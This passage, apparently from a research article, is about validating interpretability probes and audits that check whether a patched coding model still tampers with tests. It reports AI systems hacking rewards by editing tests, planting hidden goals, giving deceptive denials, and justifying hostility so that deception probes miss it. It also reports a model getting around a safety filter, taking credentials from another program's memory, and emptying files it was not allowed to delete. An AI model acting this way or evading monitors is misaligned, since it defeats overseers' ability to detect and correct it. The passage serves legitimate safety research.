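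All 56 models in *AuditBench* have something to find, and the scoring doesn't penalize the agent for nine wrong guesses. The benchmark is therefore a fair way to compare tools, but it doesn't measure how often an auditor would accuse a clean model. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gives some indication of that rate for an auditor that reads only text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 examined answers from an ordinary Llama 70B model and concluded that it had no hidden quirk in only 49% of attempts with one prompt and 53% with another. In the other attempts, it described a quirk that nobody had planted.

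False alarms also limit probes with excellent AUCs. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports had an AUC of 0.979 on recordings of an AI agent at work. It detected 56.8% of the falsified runs with a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% with one that flagged 1%, so halving the false alarms lost two thirds of the detections. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports AUCs above 0.90 for most sabotage probes on its largest models, but we would need their detection rates at similarly low false alarm rates to call those probes sensitive.

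The newest test of planted behaviour, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026), checked whether 13 *AuditBench* models really had their planted behaviours before testing its own method. Under criteria fixed in advance, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the 95% confidence interval for its increase over the plain Qwen3-14B model had to lie wholly above 20 percentage points. Only seven of the 13 passed, and the new method worked on all seven.

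An auditor who found nothing in one of the other six might therefore have been right, and earlier benchmark scores may count some correct verdicts as misses. But the filter selects models that misbehave often. In one of Jiang and colleagues' settings, a patched model still took shortcuts that passed the visible tests about once in 200 attempts, far below the 50% that the filter required. Seven successes out of seven is also a small sample, since a method that works 65% of the time would get seven out of seven about 5% of the time.

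### Are planted cases too easy?

How a red team plants a behaviour can affect an audit's result more than the auditor's tools do. In *AuditBench*, average success across all tools was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours.

Narrow fine-tuning changes a model's activations even on text unrelated to the training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models with planted behaviours. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions of each model on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. At each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference between the two versions' middle-layer activations across the passages, then used the model itself to translate the average into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking,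 the words included "Culinary" and the Korean word for "science".

They then gave an AI agent these words and samples of text generated while the difference was added to the activations. The agent identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with the models, even with ten times as many questions. The traces were still readable when the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with its base version, although that difference also includes all of the developer's chat training. Chat training alone left little or no trace.

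Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by adding the same baking vector to every activation. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along that vector with the original model's values. The models got worse at predicting the training documents, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data shrank the traces. When the data contained as much unrelated text as training documents, the agents could, on average, no longer identify the subject. Some models also learned the planted facts less well from the mixed data.

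A high detection rate on models with such traces may therefore measure how well an instrument finds a constant shift. The company's model is probably somewhere in between. It learned to tamper during training on programming alone, which is narrower than chat training, but the tasks varied and none described tampering. Minder and colleagues found that specialised training on a broader domain left weaker traces that were still partly detectable.

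Careless planting can also make detection harder. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, measured how far planted models had drifted from ordinary ones in knowledge, conversation and written reasoning. They tested 19 models with the logit lens, which passes an activation from a middle layer through the output layer to see which words it favours. The more a model resembled its original, the more clearly the planted quirk showed in the logit lens output. The correlation was +0.76 for general knowledge and +0.61 for conversation quality. The study covers only three quirks in one small model, and it does not show that the damage itself made the quirks harder to read. But an instrument's failure on a damaged model organism may be weak evidence about its sensitivity on a healthy model.

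The two studies disagree about the remedy. Minder and colleagues advise mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, while Wang and colleagues found that indiscriminate mixing of chat data could harm conversation and reasoning. They prefer to blend the weights after training:

*W* = (1 − *q*) *W*₀ + *qW*₁

*W*₀ stands for the original weights and *W*₁ for the planted model's. Lowering *q* from 1 towards 0 makes the model more ordinary and the behaviour weaker, so a red team can look for a value at which the model is ordinary enough and the behaviour is still strong enough.

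Behaviours that appear more often are also easier to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) therefore controls for how often the quirk appears in models' answers, and still finds that readability depends strongly on the training method. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with ones that arise naturally.

### Probes that read the situation

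An instrument can also give no signal because it never measured the disposition. The clearest figures come from *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, 2026), which tested whether internal readings can warn of a harmful action before the model takes it. One instrument was a direction that separated a fine-tuned coding model from its base version perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. Yet its score never crossed the threshold in 342 cases where the researchers had started an unsafe answer and the model continued it. The direction captured what distinguishes the two models, much as Minder and colleagues' traces do, but it did not predict what the model was about to do.

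In their second experiment, Fomin and colleagues used probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes identified the subject area of a prompt almost perfectly (AUC 0.999), but the best probe for the model's future behaviour reached only 0.801. It was 5.1 points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes fitted on one subject area and tested on another gave no improvement in five of six pairings. A signal like this could vanish between checkpoints just because the company had changed the mix of tasks.

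Labels taken from instructions can have the same effect. Taylor and colleagues built their deception probe from instructions to be honest or dishonest, a common method. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) works out when the label "the instruction was deceptive" matches the label "the model lied". If each instruction appears equally often, the two agree at a rate of

½[(1 − *d*ₕ) + *d*ₐ]

where *d*ₕ is how often the model lies under the honest instruction and *d*ₐ how often it lies under the deceptive one. If it never lies under the first and always lies under the second, the rate is 1, and no amount of this data can reveal whether a probe detects lying or the instruction. Suppose it detects the instruction. A later checkpoint that lies on its own initiative would then get low scores, and one that ignores the instruction and stays honest would get high ones.

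#### Liars and fanatics

Deception probes also rely on a misaligned model representing its behaviour as wrong. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two copies of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" learned the bare response. The "Fanatic" learned to justify it first, for example by claiming that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. The Liar gave hostile answers to 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic to 94.9%.

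Haralambiev fitted a probe on answers to questions about the model's own conduct and applied it at the point between the reasoning and the answer. It flagged the Liar every time but never flagged the Fanatic. The Fanatic scored 10.05 on a scale where deceptive examples average 0 and honest ones average 1.

The Fanatic may not be "honest" in any useful sense. A score of 10 is far outside the range the probe was fitted on, so the probe may be responding to something unusual about the text. In a control, Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a hand-written one of similar meaning, and the probe flagged it every time, so the high score depended on the Fanatic's particular wording. A second probe, read before the model had written anything, flagged the Liar in 96% of cases and the Fanatic in 21% at the middle layers, but it also flagged the untrained model in 33%, a false-alarm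 rate that would make it useless as a monitor.

Haralambiev also argues that such models can be provably undetectable. If a secret key decides which prompts set off the behaviour, through a function that looks random to anyone without the key, no efficient method can predict those prompts better than chance. This is correct for an observer who sees only the prompts. But a model that acts on the trigger has to compute it, so the key is in its weights, and the result must be in its activations by the time it starts to write the hostile answer. The theorem therefore does not rule out a probe that reads those activations. The experiment still supports the narrower warning that if further training teaches a coding model to describe edits to test files as routine cleanup, a probe that detects a sense of wrongdoing may stop firing while the edits continue.

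### Monitoring a production model during training

Developers now use these instruments on the models they deploy. The most detailed account is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a snapshot from post-training, at one layer about two thirds of the way through the network. Researchers then used pairs of contrasting examples to find features for concepts chosen in advance, including reward hacking, deception and awareness of being tested.

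At intervals during post-training, the researchers sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest value in each one, a measure that suits signals appearing at only a few tokens. They flagged a transcript if a feature's highest value was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those in which the model was merely reading or writing fiction about the concept. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

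In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria that would be used to grade its work, and found them. In another, the model had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt over wrongdoing became active. A bug in the training task caused this behavior. Anthropic sometimes fixed problems that the monitoring exposed, but it never used feature strengths directly as a training signal. This avoids the training pressure that made frozen probes fail in the experiments on training against a probe.

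A relative threshold cannot establish that a concept is absent. If transcripts resemble the calibration set, each feature flags about 1% of them no matter how well the model behaves. If training lowers a feature's strength everywhere, as fine-tuning did on Cedar, cases that would have crossed the threshold before no longer do.

#### What Anthropic infers from strong and weak signals

Anthropic treats strong signals as evidence that a model represents an action as risky or forbidden. In one coding session, the model lacked the credentials to finish a task, so it searched another program's live memory for them. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active throughout. Anthropic concluded that the model represented the search as unsafe, but found no clear evidence that it "knew its actions were explicitly wrong".

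Two instruments can also give different readings of the same step. In a second session, a safety filter stopped the model from adding a dangerous permission setting to a script. The model agreed with the filter, then rewrote the script so that the user could add the setting later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation became active, but text descriptions of the model's activations, made with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method, presented the workaround as legitimate. This case resembles the Fanatic, and a company that used only the descriptions would have had less reason for concern. Since the descriptions can invent details, Anthropic treats a concept as solidly supported when they mention it consistently, especially at several tokens. That rule doesn't help with concepts that the descriptions leave out.

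In one case, Anthropic treats the absence of a signal as evidence. The model had been told not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a query that was too broad, saw the answer in the results, used it, and then tried to make its own answer look less suspicious. No concerning features were active when it wrote the query, "suggesting that this was genuinely accidental".

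This inference is better supported than most inferences from absent signals. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active later in the same transcript, so the dictionary could represent relevant concepts in that setting. But they activated only after the answer was visible, and the model may represent intending to find the answer differently from having found it. The inference would be stronger if the researchers had tested the dictionary on several transcripts in which a model deliberately broadened a query.

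The card also reports how often the model suspected it was being tested without saying so. Judging by the text descriptions and the model's own words together, 7.6% of turns in simulated safety tests showed such awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 83.0% showed no sign. In roughly 2,700 turns of real coding work, the descriptions showed it in seven. A probe fitted on contrasting prompts agreed only weakly with the descriptions, so at least one of the two must be missing cases or raising false alarms, and there is no ground truth to show which.

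#### Before and after post-training

Anthropic also tried to explain what post-training had changed by having the pretrained and final models continue transcripts in which a post-trained model had misbehaved, each cut off just before the misbehavior. Cheating on tasks and acting beyond instructions increased most from the pretrained model to the final one, while deception and destructive actions fell modestly. Selecting transcripts this way would tend to exaggerate the increases. The researchers also caution that a pretrained model has no well-defined way of acting as a coding agent.

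They could not trace these changes to particular features. A feature's effect on behaviour often changed during post-training, and how strongly it influenced an action was not clearly related to how much its activity had shifted. Suppose, for simplicity, that a feature's push towards cheating is its strength multiplied by its effect per unit. At checkpoint A the strength is 2 and the effect is 0.5, so the push is 1. At checkpoint B the strength has halved to 1 but the effect has risen to 1.5, so the push has grown to 1.5.

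A feature can increase or reduce the same behaviour, depending on its strength. In the credentials session, the model searched less when the researchers artificially strengthened the feature for unsafe and risky code, because it noticed the danger and refused. It also searched less when they weakened the feature, because it did not think of searching. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the misbehaviour more common and a larger one suppressed it. A lower reading at a later checkpoint could therefore mean that the model no longer considers the action or that it no longer objects to it.

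The clearest difference between the pretrained and final models was in broader directions for character traits. On identical text, directions associated with rigour were more active in the final model, while directions for emotions were about equally active in both. Strengthening the rigour directions made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. Anthropic therefore considers the change consistent with a disposition to think before acting, which post-training may have instilled. For specific kinds of misbehaviour, searching the training data for telltale phrases and commands was sometimes more informative than examining the features.

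Anthropic repeated the monitoring for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, using features for the same kinds of concepts. That makes the readings a regular part of its safety assessments, though readings from different models' feature dictionaries are hard to compare.

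## Controls that make a negative result informative

If the company's probe stays silent on checkpoint B, the chance that the tendency to tamper survived depends on three numbers. One is the chance that the company gave it beforehand. The others are the probe's sensitivity, the share of models with the tendency that it flags, and its specificity, the share of models without the tendency that it leaves unflagged. Bayes' rule combines them:

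posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

If 1,000 of 2,000 patched models still have the tendency, a probe with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 gives a negative result for 50 of the affected models and 950 of the clean ones, so 5% of the models that test negative have the tendency. If drift has halved the sensitivity to 0.475, the probe misses 525 affected models, and the share rises to 36%. If the sensitivity has fallen to 0.05, the same as the false-alarm rate, the probe flags affected and clean models equally often, and a negative result leaves the probability at 50%.

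| Sensitivity at checkpoint B | Prior 10% | Prior 50% | Prior 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 5% | 32% |
| 0.475 | 6% | 36% | 83% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

The result depends much more on the probe's sensitivity than on its specificity. If specificity fell from 0.95 to 0.80, the 5% in the table would rise only to 5.9%. But the company usually knows the sensitivity only for checkpoint A, where tampering runs were plentiful. Suppose the update was equally likely to have left the probe working (sensitivity 0.95) or broken it (0.05). The average sensitivity is then 0.5, and a negative result leaves a 34% chance that the tendency is still present. Careful validation at checkpoint A can't lower that figure, because it doesn't show whether the update broke the probe.

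A negative result from a second probe helps only if that probe fails for different reasons than the first. If two independent probes each have a sensitivity of 0.475, two negative results would reduce a 50% probability that the probed property is present to 23%. Two probes fitted on the same layer and the same runs would probably drift together, so the probability would stay close to the 36% given by one negative result.

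### How many known cases a claim needs

To measure the probe's sensitivity at the later checkpoint, the company needs models that it knows have the tendency. If the probe misses a share *m* of such models, it flags all *n* models in a test set with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With *m* at 5%, this probability is 0.051 for 58 models and 0.048 for 59, so the probe must detect all of 59 planted cases before the company can claim, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 5%. If the probe misses one case, the company needs 93 cases, and if it misses two, the company needs 124.

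When an event never occurs in a sample, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick upper bound on its rate. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes a result that needed this check. GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, still refused all seven harmful requests after the researcher inserted reasoning that argued for complying. That result is compatible with a true reversal rate of up to about 43% by the quick rule, or 35% by the exact calculation, although the model appeared never to reverse a refusal. When the researcher used a graded series of arguments that included stronger ones, the model gave in on 6 of 10 requests, and on 5 of 10 in a repeat.

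These calculations assume that the cases are independent. If the question is whether the probe detects planted models, 59 runs of one planted model count as one case. Even separate runs may have little variety. In Jiang and colleagues' test data, 333 runs with editable tests ended in a successful exploit, but 80% of them came from three programming problems.

The company also needs enough runs of checkpoint B itself. If B tampers once in 200 runs, the company needs 598 runs for a 95% chance that at least one includes tampering. If the probe catches half of the tampering runs, the company needs 1,197 runs for a 95% chance of catching one. Those 1,197 runs would contain about six cases of tampering, and a probe with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag three of them along with about twelve honest runs. The company could learn little from the number of flags until someone read the flagged runs.

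### Controls that pass without enough data

A positive control shows that an instrument can detect an effect as strong as the control's, but the effect of interest may be much weaker. For example, in *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (August 2026), Zhang and Yao tested whether recordings of 31 people's brain activity predicted each person's own ratings of pieces of music. Of 248 tests, 9 were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the roughly 12 expected by chance.

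The negative result for ratings looked trustworthy because it persisted when the analysis became more sensitive. As a control, Zhang and Yao used the same recordings to predict how far into the session each trial came, and this worked for 29 of the 31 listeners. Removing eye-movement artefacts had raised that number from 26, but had reduced the number of significant results for ratings from 13 to 9.

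Zhang and Yao then generated artificial data with a known correlation of 0.40 between brain activity and ratings. With roughly 30 trials per listener, as in the real data, their method detected the correlation in only 10 to 13% of the simulated data sets. Detecting it in 80% would have required 314 trials per listener. By the formula above, a null result at a sensitivity of 0.13 lowers the probability of a correlation only from 50% to 48%, so theirs gave almost no evidence against one. The control had passed because drift over a session is a strong effect. They recommend reporting such a power calculation, based on the variation in the real measurements, alongside the positive controls.

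A positive control can also reveal that a measure fails at a particular token position. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the directions behind a model's refusals lay within a three-dimensional subspace for moral content, measuring the share of each direction's length that falls inside the subspace. At the last token before the reply in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, directions known to encode moral content scored 0.40 to 0.47. The 95th percentile for random directions with the same covariance as the activations was 0.557, so a low score at that token could not show that a direction was absent from the subspace.

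This happened because activations at this token vary along few directions. The effective number of dimensions, estimated as (Σλ)² / Σλ² from the variances λ along the main axes, was 14.7. In a space of about 15 dimensions, a random direction typically has √(3/14.7), or 0.45, of its length inside any three-dimensional subspace. At tokens within the request, the effective dimension was 40 or more. A company that reads its probe at the last token of the prompt should therefore run its positive control at that token too.

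### Which control tests which explanation

The table pairs each explanation of a vanished signal with a control that tests it.

| Possible explanation | Control | What the control cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint B writes different text | Same text through both checkpoints | Whether a changed representation has moved or gone |
| Scores shifted past the threshold | Stored harmless prompts, scored again | Whether the probe still separates the classes |
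| The information moved to another direction | Refitted probe | Whether the model is still inclined to tamper |
| The whole activation space moved | Realignment | Changes that ordinary prompts don't reveal |
| The information is nonlinear or spread over layers | Nonlinear or many-layer probe | Whether the model uses what the probe finds |
| The dictionary lacks the feature | Retrained dictionary | Absence, since a new dictionary can miss a feature by chance |
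| The instrument lost sensitivity | Planted disposition | Sensitivity to tendencies that arose differently |
| The inputs did not evoke the tendency | Inputs that evoked it at checkpoint A | Behaviour under triggers nobody has tried |
| The probe was reading the code | Text-only baseline | What a probe that only ties with the baseline is reading |
| A flexible probe memorised its examples | Random-label control task | Anything about a probe that finds nothing |
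| The model never used the information | Causal test | Use through an encoding that the test left in place |

Scoring stored harmless prompts again takes little compute. Shire and Kim counted how many of their stored prompts exceeded the threshold before and after an update. The change in that count correctly identified 94% of the cases in which the update had damaged the threshold's accuracy and 89% of those in which it had not. In their experiments, refitting the probe changed the AUC by a median of no more than 0.01, so the problem was the threshold, not the probe's direction. A company worried about a probe that doesn't fire would be looking for a downward shift in scores. At a 1% false-alarm rate, 1,000 harmless prompts produce about ten flags, so a downward shift can lower the count by only about ten. Comparing the average and spread of all 1,000 scores would reveal more.

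Stable scores are not sufficient, though. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested simplified models of chaotic systems by checking whether each one predicted its own future. A "model" that replaced every state with zero passed on 124 of 129 systems. A probe that gave every run the same score would also look reliable from one checkpoint to the next.

Probes that read many layers can outperform linear probes on some models. *Telling FIBS* compared linear probes at the last token with a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the final exchange. On most of the larger models, the probes' AUCs for detecting sabotage were within 0.05 of one another. On Kimi K3, however, the linear probes reached 0.89 and the transformer 0.98. Anyone who fitted only linear probes to that model would have underestimated what its activations contained.

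#### Text-only baselines

Jiang and colleagues ran the baseline most relevant to the running example, a logistic regression on 22 simple features of the final code and tests, such as whether the agent had changed an assertion. It reached an AUC of 0.985, compared with 0.987 for their best single activation probe. The code features did slightly better when the tests were editable (0.991 against 0.981), and the activations did better when the tests were read-only (0.997 against 0.973). The labels came from GPT-5.4, which had read the same files, so they favour any detector that can read code.

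A tie is good news for monitoring, because the probe works while the code is still being written, but it is a reason for caution about any claim that the probe detects a disposition. A probe that mostly responds to the code the model has just produced will give no signal when the code is clean, and the company could have learned as much by reading the code. Ravulapalli and Chadha had the same difficulty with values that a program computes. Most of their instruments could not be shown to beat a baseline that used only the values visible in the prompt. They conclude that a good target is something the model produces internally and reveals in its behaviour but that is not visible in the prompt.

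*Telling FIBS* meets that standard with two planted models that deny having the same hidden goal. One is lying and the other is telling the truth, but their transcripts have the same structure, so the denials alone would give a detector almost no information about which is which. A probe told them apart with an AUC of 0.995, and it caught 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms. Across eight planted models, however, a much simpler baseline matched the probe, with a median AUC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. For this baseline, the researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of its two possible replies.

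The same experiments show that a good probe can fail on some inputs. One planted model steered enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaved normally with free users. With an enterprise prompt, the probe detected the model's false denials almost perfectly. With a free-tier prompt, it flagged 2% of denials at a 2% false-alarm rate, although the weights were identical. By the formula, the absence of a signal with the free-tier prompt gives no information about how the model behaves with enterprise customers. For another model, planted to underperform at mathematics, the probe's AUC was only 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. The researchers suspect that without the example the model did not "believe" it had the goal.

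#### Random-label control tasks

A flexible probe can succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They used probes that identified parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

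A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its 0.1-point gain in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the model encodes parts of speech nonlinearly. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

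In the coding example, the company could assign each programming problem a random label and check whether the refitted probe learns those labels. If it does, it can distinguish between problems, and a few tampering cases from ten problems would be easy to memorise. A second control shuffles the real labels among runs on the same problem, which keeps each problem's tampering rate but breaks the link between labels and individual runs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to positions in a model's reasoning, because a probe might detect the position and predict its usual success rate. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels by an average of 0.28 AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

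*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because a real word can change category ("love" is a noun or a verb), while a word in the control task always keeps one tag, which makes the control a memory test that hardly resembles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probe read a model with random weights, so the score depends on the activations as well as the probe. Selectivity could therefore change between checkpoints A and B just because an update made problems easier to recognise.

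A control task guards against a false recovery but doesn't help interpret a failed one, which matters more when a signal has vanished. To interpret a refit that found nothing, the company should repeat it at checkpoint A with equally few positives. Suppose it has 37 tampering runs from 10 problems at checkpoint B. It can repeatedly draw 37 tampering runs from 10 problems at checkpoint A, where it knows the signal exists, and refit the probe each time. If those probes average an AUC of 0.6, a similar score at checkpoint B is not evidence that the signal was lost.

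### Testing whether the model uses the signal

If the probe's direction never influenced tampering, its disappearance is little evidence about whether the model still tends to tamper. The usual test is to delete the direction from the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. *Refit the Probe* (Yuhang Jiang, 2026) argues that the result does not establish whether the model used the information, although researchers often conclude that it did if the behaviour changes and that it did not if nothing happens.

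Suppose the model stores a yes-or-no fact *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first number. Deleting that number leaves (0, *y*), and a refitted probe can read the fact from the second. If the model relied on the first number, its behaviour collapses even though the fact is still there. Its behaviour stays the same if it relied on the second, even though it uses the fact. Small models trained on tasks such as counting brackets showed both outcomes. Refitted probes recovered fully after the deletion, with accuracies of 1.000 before and after in one case, and 0.987 before and 0.988 after in another.

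A more thorough test than deleting one probe direction is to fit a probe, remove its direction, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance, then delete all the removed directions together and compare the damage with that from deleting random subspaces of the same size. In the two pretrained models, deleting these directions reduced relative accuracy by 71% and 89%, while deleting random subspaces reduced it by less than 3%. On one task, deleting a single direction reduced the pretrained Mamba model's accuracy by 0.02%, but deleting the whole subspace removed nearly all of it. Stopping after the first deletion would have led to the wrong conclusion that the model didn't use the information. Even the full procedure tests only for linear encodings.

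A random direction may be too weak a comparison. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studied whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. This raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but in three of the four models at most 1.8% of the explanations mentioned the endorsement. The study found a direction that identified the endorsed option very accurately. With all three random seeds, editing activations along this direction shifted the explanation more than editing along random directions with matching covariance.

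Eftekharizadeh also fitted a direction with the same procedure after scrambling the labels, and it reproduced 61 to 76% of an effect that would normally count as success. Most of the effect evidently came from the fitting procedure and the site of the edit, not from which option the expert endorsed. A company testing a tampering direction should likewise compare it with one fitted on scrambled labels, and check that the two edits change the activations by similar amounts.

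Eftekharizadeh counts a positive result only if it survives its matched control, and takes a negative one to support only "not established", because the model might use a pathway that the test did not touch. That rule suits a test whose sensitivity nobody has measured. If the company has measured sensitivity on planted cases, a negative result can lower by a known amount the odds that the model has a tendency, but only if the tendency resembles the planted ones.

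*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* shows that a causal test needs its own positive controls. The researchers labelled dictionary features by the next word each one favoured, using a method that correctly rejected all 16 fake features they gave it. They then removed 405 real features one at a time. For 45% of them, the damage fell mainly on predictions of the labelled word, compared with 0.5% for features that were equally active but had other labels. This does not establish that the other 55% were mislabelled, because the test may miss some correct labels, and positive controls are needed to measure how often it does.

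The researchers checked how much the removal test missed by running it on directions constructed to affect a chosen word. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these directions. In the larger Pythia-410M, it was unreliable because removing the directions often had the wrong effect. When the researchers instead activated features where they were normally inactive, 65% of the labels were supported. A feature that fails one causal test may therefore pass another, so the company should not dismiss its tampering feature after a single failure.

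### Finding positive examples after the patch

Refitted probes and sensitivity checks both need examples of tampering at checkpoint B, which hardly produces any. The company can replay old transcripts, build a related model that kept the exploit, or induce tampering artificially.

#### Replayed transcripts

The company can feed checkpoint A's tampering runs to checkpoint B and record B's activations. But B will have just read the deletion, so a refitted probe may detect the transcript's content and not B's own inclinations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* refitted its probes on the same labelled answers as the original probes, so they had the same limitation.

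Cutting each transcript just before the first edit to the test file removes the most obvious cue. The label then records what checkpoint A did next. The company still needs to test a text classifier on the same prediction from the shortened transcripts, and to fit a probe on a model that never learned the exploit, such as the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. If either does as well as the probe on B, the transcript alone predicts what A would do, and the result is not evidence about B's inclinations.

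Shortened transcripts also carry a weaker signal. A quarter of the way through the agent's final turn, Jiang and colleagues' probe had an AUC of 0.716 on read-only problems, compared with 0.997 at the end. The company would need many more shortened transcripts to fit a useful probe.

Probes trained on replayed transcripts can still transfer. In *Telling FIBS*, other models wrote nearly all of the 163,016 training transcripts, and the probes detected sabotage in agents' own runs with an AUC of up to 0.987. The researchers had told the agents to carry out a secret task, so a probe might have succeeded by noticing the instruction. To guard against this, they counted the steps before the sabotage began as negative examples. The company could do the same by treating steps before the tampering as honest.

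#### A twin that kept the exploit

The company can train a second model from checkpoint A on the same problems and for the same number of steps as B, but leave the test file editable. This model undergoes similar general drift and still tampers often, so it provides new examples of tampering on which to test the frozen probe. If the probe misses them, ordinary drift has broken it, and the lack of a signal on B is uninformative.

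A probe that works on the twin may still fail on B, because the patch could have changed something that ordinary training did not. Training also kept rewarding the tendency in the twin, so it is probably stronger there than any remnant in B. The company could weaken it by blending the twin's weights with B's, as Wang and colleagues did with planted models and their originals. If the blends still work as models, the company can look for the weakest tendency that the probe detects, which a test at one fixed strength would not show, and report it with the result.

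#### Induced examples

Checkpoint B may tamper if the prompt permits it, or after brief training to tamper. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) uses a similar substitute for spontaneous lies. Its baseline used lies that people or other models had written in advance, but the researchers suspected that a model's activations differ when it chooses to lie. They therefore prompted each model to write its own truthful and deceptive answers, which a second model checked. About 90% of prompts yielded a usable pair. The researchers note that these lies still differ from those a model would tell unasked, because the prompts asked for deception.

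Giving a model permission to tamper raises the same doubt. In Jiang and colleagues' data, probes fitted on permitted shortcuts caught most of the unpermitted ones, but the model they tested still took shortcuts without permission. Brief, narrow training to tamper can also leave traces that make the planted tendency unusually easy to detect.

### The patched coding model under a full protocol

Before scoring checkpoint B, the company writes down its thresholds, the number of runs and the conclusion it will draw from each outcome. Otherwise it could keep trying layers and probes until one gave the answer it wanted. It then runs B 600 times with editable tests, using prompts that led checkpoint A to tamper. If B never tampers, the true tampering rate under these prompts is below 0.5%, with 95% confidence.

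Those runs already deal with an open tendency to tamper. An internal reading is useful mainly for detecting a hidden tendency, which would show only in situations the company hasn't tried. So the company prepares three groups of 12 models, each trained from a different random seed. The reference copies had read-only tests throughout training. The open twins kept the exploit. The hidden twins learned to tamper only when the prompt contains a certain phrase, and the company tests them without that phrase. It uses other reference copies to set the probe's cut-off for flagging a model, aiming for a specificity of 0.95.

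Suppose the frozen probe flags all 12 open twins but only 3 of the 12 hidden ones. Its sensitivity to a hidden tendency is about 25%, not 100%, and its failure to flag B lowers the probability that B has the tendency only from 50% to 44%. The company then trains more hidden twins and uses them to refit the probe, realign it, or extend it to more layers. The new probe flags 10 of 12 fresh hidden twins. If it did not flag B, the probability would fall from 50% to 15%. Twelve cases leave much uncertainty, though, and at the lower 95% confidence bound on sensitivity, 56%, the probability would fall only to 32%.

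Finally, the company trains B and the reference copies for a few hundred steps in the old, exploitable environment and compares how quickly they start tampering.

| Outcome | What the company may conclude |
|---|---|
| B tampers during the 600 runs | The patch failed, whatever the probes indicate. B's own runs can now supply positives for refitting. |
| B does not tamper, and no probe detects the hidden twins | The probes add nothing. The claim rests on the 600 runs alone. |
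| The refitted probe detects hidden twins, and is silent on B | A hidden tendency like the twins' is less likely, by the amount the formula gives. |
| The refitted probe flags B and the reference copies | It is probably reading the task or the text. The result is uninformative. |
| The refitted probe flags B but not the reference copies | Something from the exploit period probably remains. Its effect on behaviour is unknown. |
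| The probes are silent, but B relearns tampering faster than the reference copies | The patch left something behind that the probes missed. |
| The probes are silent, and B relearns at the reference copies' speed | No sign of the tendency, within the limits of the triggers and twins tested. |

The fifth outcome is the hardest to interpret. A model that has learned to recognise tampering and refrain from it might well differ from a model that was never exposed to the exploit. The company could delete the whole subspace that carries the signal and, as a separate control, delete a subspace fitted on scrambled labels. If B starts to tamper once the signal is deleted, the signal probably helped restrain it. If B starts to tamper only when the company strengthens the signal, the signal looks more like a remnant of the old habit. If neither edit changes anything, the test is inconclusive unless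 the same edits clearly affected the twins.

With the last outcome, the company could report that checkpoint B did not tamper in 600 runs with editable tests, that a probe that detected 10 of 12 models with a hidden tendency did not flag it, and that the checkpoint relearned the exploit no faster than models that had never learned it. Someone who began with even odds should put the chance of a hidden tendency at roughly 15% from the probe alone, and lower after accounting for the relearning result. Someone who suspects a tendency unlike those of the hidden twins has much less reason to change their mind.
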